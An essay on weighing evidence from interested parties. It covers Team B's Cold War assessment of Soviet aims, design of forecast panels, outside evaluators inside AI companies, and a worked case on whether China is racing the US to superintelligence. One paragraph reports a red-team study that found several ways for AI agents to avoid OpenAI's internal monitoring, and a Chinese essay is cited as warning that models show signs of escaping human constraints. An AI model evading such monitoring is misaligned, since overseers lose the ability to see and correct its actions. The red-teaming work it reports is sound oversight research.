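Three outside teams received the same secret evidence as the agencies' analysts. Two studied Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third studied Soviet aims, and is the one people usually mean by Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official, and Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency. Officials and Pipes chose the members, and the team stated in its own report that the organisers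 had deliberately picked people who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

Pipes and his colleagues argued that the agencies spent too much effort counting weapons and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. They believed the Soviet Union wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win such a war. They also made some testable predictions, including that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had about 235. They had no evidence that the Soviet navy had a way to find American submarines without listening for them, but suggested that it might have deployed one anyway. The Air Force had reasoned in much the same way about missing launch sites in 1961. Garthoff, looking back with most of the records open, judged that nearly all the team's criticisms had been wrong and that they had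 always made the threat look larger.

In a 1986 article, *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, Pipes replied that his team's job had been to interpret Soviet aims, and that Soviet military writers openly discussed how to win a nuclear war. War plans released after the Cold War partly support him, since they show that the Soviet alliance prepared to use many nuclear weapons early in a European war. Defenders can also point to the low official forecasts of the 1960s. But preparing to fight a nuclear war is different from expecting to win it. John Hines and colleagues, who interviewed former Soviet officials for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), concluded that Americans had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness. And by 1976 the agencies' forecasts of new Soviet missiles were already becoming too high, so the team was pushing them further in the wrong direction.

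Its conclusions reached the newspapers before Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977. Several members, including Pipes and Nitze, were also campaigning for higher military spending through a group called the Committee on the Present Danger. The members may have believed the report, but the organisers had picked them for their sombre views, so a reader could have guessed its conclusion from the list of names. That they reached it was therefore almost no evidence that it was correct. Only their arguments could support it, and most of the public could not see the evidence behind them.

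### Choosing opponents and keeping score

The institute also chose people with extreme views, which was reasonable because it wanted to find out what divided the two sides. It therefore recruited both sides in equal numbers and did not present either group's median as the answer. The organisers of Team B recruited only one side and let it correct the agencies, and nobody appointed a team known for taking a milder view of the Soviet Union.

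Suppose the colonel and the campaigner want to review the evidence on the rival's missile together. Each could name two engineers, and the four could agree on a fifth or draw one by lot from a list both sides accept. The panel's members can still share a mistake, but nobody can predict their verdict from who appointed them. If the purpose is to find the most likely answer, the panel should also include people with no strong view, whom both sides tend to forget.

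All five panel members need the same files, including those that one side thinks unimportant. Sharing evidence is not enough, however, because Team B's members had the agencies' secrets and still reached conclusions that the evidence did not support. Each panel member should therefore write down a probability before the meeting, so that a confident speaker can't pull everyone towards his own figure, and another afterwards. If the panel's report gives only an average, readers won't know whether the five agreed on 50 per cent or split between 10 and 90.

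Someone outside the panel should keep the forecasts and publish the scores, even if the panel has broken up. If Team B had given a probability and a date for each of its claims, its supporters and critics would have had less to argue about in the 1980s. The engineers should also include some questions that will be answered soon. Forecasts about next year's flights won't settle what the rival wants in ten years, but they may show that someone's probabilities are regularly 20 points too high.

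### Evaluators inside AI companies

Disputes about AI are harder to settle because companies hold much of the evidence, though some now let outsiders examine it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring the stage of training in which models learn from rewards when they began, though it now does so for its most capable models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company within agreed limits. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

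These evaluators don't depend on sales of OpenAI's products, so the arrangement removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But they have a reason to be lenient, because they need the company to give them access again, and a reason to be harsh, because they need a reputation for finding problems. Nobody has measured how large either effect is. The company also still chooses its evaluators and helps set the limits of their work, much as a manufacturer chooses which toxicologist to send to a regulator.

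The right to publish partly makes up for this, because a company that could bury critical reports would leave the public with only the favourable ones. METR's October findings were awkward for the company whose cooperation it needs, so they deserve more weight than favourable findings would have. A favourable report deserves the most weight when the evaluators list what they asked to see but did not get, and when another group with different funders has tested the same system.

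## A worked case: is China racing the United States to superintelligence?

The claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, has influenced American policy on chips, safety rules and military spending. It combines five claims: Chinese models are close behind American ones, China has the computing power to lead, its companies aim at superintelligence, its government directs such an effort, and China would refuse mutual limits. Each could be true while the others are false, but people who have evidence for one often argue as if they had shown all five.

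### How the race story began

Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. AGI is AI that can do most mental work as well as the best people. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the Pentagon, cited China when they asked for a bigger military AI budget.

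Starting in October 2022, the Biden administration used the race to justify restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The Trump administration used it to justify removing rules and spreading American technology as widely as possible. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and speakers dismissed other approaches to regulation as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

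People have therefore used the same story to argue for opposite policies. Hearing someone repeat it is weak evidence about China, because many people would have reason to repeat it whatever China was doing.

### Are Chinese models close behind?

The newest measurements put Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, cites an Epoch AI report that put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to copy. On an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, the best American model scores 65 and the best Chinese one 47.

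The gap looks small by other measures. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year.

Percentages like these depend heavily on the scale. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives a gap of 2.7 per cent on a ranking based on which answers users prefer. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent, though the models would be no different. On the usual formula for such rankings, a lead of 39 points means users would prefer the American model about 56 times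 in 100. A gap in months is easier to interpret, because it measures how long ago American companies released a model as good as China's best.

Evaluators disagree about the size of the gap even when they measure it in months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the same model and one other only four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, and an American agency may well like to find America ahead. But CAISI also found that the model did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested, and a company has less chance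 to prepare a model for tests it can't see. CAISI's larger figure could therefore be due to better tests just as easily as to a political motive.

The date of a measurement matters too. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September. Someone could quote the July ranking to alarm an audience or the September ranking to reassure it.

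American companies that want lighter rules gain from a small gap. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, used Kimi K3's success to argue against heavy regulation. Chinese companies and newspapers also gain from a small gap. People who want to slow AI down gain from a large one, because it leaves more room to do so. Supporters of chip controls want the gap to be small enough to worry about but large enough to show that the controls work. Despite these interests, recent estimates mostly fall between four and nine months. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. The claim that China is close behind is well supported if "close" means within a year.

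All these figures compare publicly available models. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models while it gets better at detecting misuse, so Chinese models may soon look closer to the best American ones than they are. A Chinese model that led on several private tests for months would show that the gap had closed, but a week at the top of one ranking would not.

### Does China have the computing power to lead?

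Training and running advanced AI takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many calculations per second. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated in November, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 by early 2028. The data centre is one of the largest in China, but Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that it has only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

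Epoch estimated these numbers itself instead of relying on Huawei. Its analysts counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite photographs, then calculated how much heat it could remove and therefore how much electricity the site could use. They checked the power figure against the site's substation and backup generators, and estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. American analysts had weaker evidence than this when they believed in the missile gap.

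One site can't show how much computing power a whole country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two national estimates that colleagues made in April 2026 without telling each other their numbers. The estimate based on a chip count was about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and the one based on the workload of Chinese AI services was about 2.8 million.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The second estimate divides a minimum of 558,000 by 0.2, on the assumption that 20 per cent of China's AI chips are working at any moment. Its author thought the share could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent, which would give answers from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

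The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimates a higher total. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report from October 2026, puts the institute's figures at 4.6 million now and 8.8 million in 2027, including smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even so, the institute says the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI.

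China stays only half a year behind, although the institute calculates that a 16-fold advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. By its calculation, Chinese companies recover half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, and China rejected the accusation. If the institute is right, distillation helps China keep up but would be much less useful for taking the lead, because a company in front has no stronger model to copy.

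China is also unlikely to make enough chips of its own soon. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Huawei's computing output from Chinese memory alone would therefore be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

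People who expect China to lead often point out that it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, answers that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that power is little use for AI without advanced chips. The 2030s are harder to predict. A LessWrong commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a paper about Huawei's systems, gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if China learns to make the most advanced chipmaking machines and the United States runs short of power. Evidence about chip factories would change the answer most, since China can build power stations much faster than it can master those machines.

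### Nvidia and Anthropic on chip exports

Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. It designed a weaker chip, the H20, for that market, but Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold none there in one quarter of 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued on a podcast in April 2026 that China already has enough computing power to build frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him as reasoning that China makes 60 per cent of the world's "mainstream chips" and could link together four or ten times as many because it has plenty of energy. If he is right, export controls reduce Nvidia's sales without holding China back.

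Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and does not sell chips. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, although Chinese models are not far behind. In Senate testimony for the company, Tarun Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. He had been one of the officials behind the chip controls under Biden, so his reputation was at stake as well as his employer's business. But he told the senators that the Biden administration had acted too slowly.

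Each company reads China in a way that suits its business, but outsiders can check some of the facts. ChinaTalk points out that "mainstream" chips include the ones in washing machines and car engines, which can't train AI, and that Huawei's main AI chip is slightly worse for training than even the H20. Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* makes the best case for Huang. It argues that comparing single chips is misleading because Huawei's strength lies in systems that link many weaker ones. That is a good point about design, but Huawei still has to make the chips, and Epoch's forecast covers its total output. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a ten-day trip to Chinese companies in 2026, also found that shortages of computing power were holding them back. Anthropic's view is closer to the evidence on whether China has enough chips now.

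Nvidia's case is stronger over the long term because controls give China a reason to build its own industry. ServerNews reports that Huawei has brought forward a new training chip by nine months, to early 2027. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips. Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and nobody can observe how fast it would have built one without the controls.

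The effect of selling more chips is easier to estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which supports the controls, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so that many would have roughly doubled ChinaTalk's April total. These estimates do not depend on Anthropic's motives or on whether China would use the chips to pursue superintelligence.

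### Do Chinese companies aim at superintelligence?

The chief executives of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's Eddie Wu told the company's annual conference that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. By the swap test, someone who accepts similar statements from Altman as evidence of OpenAI's goals should also accept these as evidence of the Chinese companies' goals.

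Announcing grand aims also attracts investors and researchers, so a company might do it even if it mainly wanted to sell chatbots. Spending is better evidence than announcements because it costs more. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for the largest Chinese ones. But a company with the same aims might spend less because it has less money and can't buy the chips. Chinese investment is also growing slightly faster than American investment, at over 80 per cent a year, according to some analyses.

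*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, argued that the Chinese "don't really believe in" superintelligence or in AI that improves itself, because if they did, they would not accept being a year or two behind. It said China plans to follow closely and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. This reading suits the blog's support for AI safety rules, since rules disadvantage America less if China isn't trying to reach superintelligence first.

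Evidence since then fits this view less well. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers now say, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, that their own models are speeding up their research. Yet Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026), technology leaders played down China's chances of taking the lead. They may have been candid, or may have wanted more state help and less attention from Washington.

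The evidence therefore supports the claim for a few companies but not for the whole industry. Research budgets would be better evidence than more speeches, especially if they showed how much computing power a company devotes to building AI that can do AI research.

### Does the government direct such an effort?

China's published plans treat AI mainly as a way to improve the economy. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the government's most detailed AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't gathered the country's chips into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

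*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Several leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models, which would be unusual in a secret programme. The reported order to use Chinese chips suggests that the government cares more about self-sufficiency than about reaching superintelligence within a few years, since a government with that goal would probably want the best chips it could get from anywhere. It could also be preparing for a much longer race.

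A government with a secret programme might publish exactly the same plans, as the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons while expanding its work on them. The important question is how likely outsiders would be to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts by giving a 20 per cent chance to a centrally directed programme. She thinks outsiders would have found convincing signs of a real one 60 per cent of the time, because it would need vast numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and would have found false signs of an imaginary one 5 per cent of the time. They have found none, so her new odds are:

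1/4 × 40/95 = 0.105, or about 10 per cent

If she thinks China could hide the chips among ordinary data centres and lowers the chance of finding real signs to 20 per cent, the answer is about 17 per cent.

The newest evidence is harder to interpret. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that Beijing has never considered superintelligence, which a government has to take seriously before it will race to build it. But the essay treats superintelligence as a danger, and a government that believed this would also have more reason to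 want limits.

American AI companies and military contractors can use the belief that Beijing is directing a race to ask for money and lighter rules. The Chinese government benefits if people think it only wants better factories, because foreign governments would then have less reason to restrict its access to chips. An order from Beijing to move chips and researchers from several companies into one project would be much stronger evidence of a race than another official plan.

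### Would China refuse mutual limits?

The best recent test came in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development so that safety work could keep up. Companies in the United States and other democracies would coordinate first, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments and verify their compliance. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that the Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance.

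This is weak evidence that China would refuse mutual limits, because Amodei had not offered equal ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he also wanted tighter restrictions on chips and distillation so that China could not overtake. The Chinese government would probably have rejected that package whether or not it was willing to accept equal limits. President Trump also rejected a slowdown. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

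China shows some signs of being willing to agree to limits on AI. Transformer cites a 2026 newspaper report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, and the *Qiushi* essay gives Chinese officials who want limits something to quote. But China could say these things without meaning them, and it would gain from slowing the country in front. That interest could lead it to accept a fair agreement or to propose one that binds only the leader.

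Amodei also has a stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead commercially and preparing to sell shares when he published the proposal, and a leading company may have less to lose if everyone slows down. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have also examined the commercial and political interests behind Anthropic's policies. They may be right, but a Chinese university has its own reasons to look for such interests.

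Only a formal offer that bound both countries equally and allowed inspections in both would properly test the claim. Until someone makes one, confident statements about how China would answer mostly reflect what the speaker already believed.

### Who gains from the story, and from denying it

The strongest charge against the race story comes from the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote as concluding that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe the story, and others may be inflating the threat deliberately. Transformer gives examples of people who gained from the story. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay in 2024 urging America to build trillions of dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests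 in energy companies, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. In 2025 an OpenAI executive and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China gain superiority in AI.

The best reply is that a self-serving claim can be true. Companies had an obvious motive to say that Chinese models were close behind, and measurements show that they are. The argument for caution about slowing down also doesn't depend on all five claims. If American companies stopped for two years and Chinese ones kept working at their usual pace, China would probably take the lead even if nobody in Beijing was aiming for superintelligence. Aschenbrenner may have invested in data centres because he believed his own essay, in which case the fund is evidence of confidence more than dishonesty.

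The charge of motivated reasoning is stronger against the claim that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. Outsiders can check little of the evidence, and what they can check mostly points the other way, so listeners have had to rely on testimony from people with a stake in the matter. Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project is the clearest example.

Critics of the race story deserve the same scrutiny. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the article's author works. The foundation worries about catastrophes from AI, and slowing AI would be easier if China were not racing. But it also funded two of the research organisations that, by Transformer's account, shaped the chip controls, and it has close links with Anthropic. The article criticises both organisations and Anthropic,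 so it is hard to see the piece as simply serving the funder.

A bigger problem is that the critics rely on one another. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, and Rendall and colleagues cite the same paper, so these sources do not confirm the critics' view independently. The critics' descriptions of the Chinese plans are easier to trust than their conclusions about motives, because anyone who reads Chinese can check the plans.

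People who want to pause or ban advanced AI perhaps have the strongest wish to believe that China is willing to stop, because a ban in one country would achieve much less than a joint one. A campaigner who treats the *Qiushi* essay as proof that Beijing would sign a treaty should ask how she would have treated a *Qiushi* essay that promised victory in the race.

Chinese companies also have mixed motives for what they say. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei sells chips, so it benefits if customers believe this. An AI company might get more chips from the state by complaining of shortages, or attract more investors by boasting of success. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about Huawei's systems and his own company's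 computing power. Private remarks are less likely to be advertising, though a reader also has to ask who leaked them and why.

### An argument in which nobody defined "racing"

In 2025 a member of LessWrong, a forum whose users care about reasoning well, accused the community of failing to admit its mistakes about China. The post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, listed old predictions that now looked wrong. The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy had said that non-Western countries posed "no appreciable risk", and another user had written that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete over AGI. DeepSeek had since released models that nearly matched American ones.

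Leahy replied that he had been describing the situation two years earlier and had since changed his mind. The journalist Garrison Lovely said that he had never claimed China was not racing. He had pointed out in 2024 that a 793-page report to the US Congress gave no evidence for one commissioner's statement that China was racing. Lovely still did not think DeepSeek showed that "China" was racing, because a company's success is different from a government programme.

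The poster asked Lovely what would change his mind. Lovely suggested that a government would be racing if it took dramatic action, such as putting a large share of the country's computing power into a project it owned or funded. The poster rejected this, saying the race was already happening and China had "obviously caught up". They were arguing about different claims. The poster had evidence that Chinese models were close behind, while Lovely was asking for evidence that the government directed an effort to build AGI. Both could have been right, but each thought the other was refusing to reconsider.

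The author was also too confident about the models, because Britain's AI Security Institute later put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from that spring, made the same mistake. It predicted that China would probably match American models within the year, although it added that America would keep its advantage in chips. Forecasts about China have therefore been wrong in both directions, but the post listed only the complacent mistakes.

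If racing is left undefined, people can always say that it has started, and policy arguments about keeping a lead have the same problem. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead on, by how much and for how long. When Qian visited Washington, several people told her that America should get further ahead of China before slowing down. She asked how far would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Someone who never names a number can always say that the lead is still too small.

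The table gives each of the five claims a resolution criterion, with thresholds that are open to argument.

| Claim | Evidence so far | Resolution criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are close behind | Strong, if "close" means within a year | True if, on 31 December 2027, the best public Chinese model scores at least as high on Epoch AI's capabilities index as the best American model that was public a year earlier |
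| China has the computing power to lead | Strong evidence against until about 2028; little evidence either way for the 2030s | True if Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies, including capacity they rent abroad, have at least as much AI computing power as American ones at the end of 2030 |
| Its companies aim at superintelligence | Moderate for a few companies; weak for the industry | True if, by the end of 2027, at least two of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu name superintelligence as a goal in an official company document and each uses at least 200,000 H100-equivalents to train models |
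| Its government directs such an effort | Moderate evidence against, though a secret programme is possible | True if, by the end of 2028, official documents or two independent investigations show that a project the state owns or pays for uses at least a third of China's AI computing power to build AGI or superintelligence |
| It would refuse mutual limits | Very weak either way, because nobody has made an equal offer | True if the United States formally offers limits and inspections that apply equally to both countries, and China rejects them or gives no answer within a year; no result if there is no such offer by the end of 2028 |
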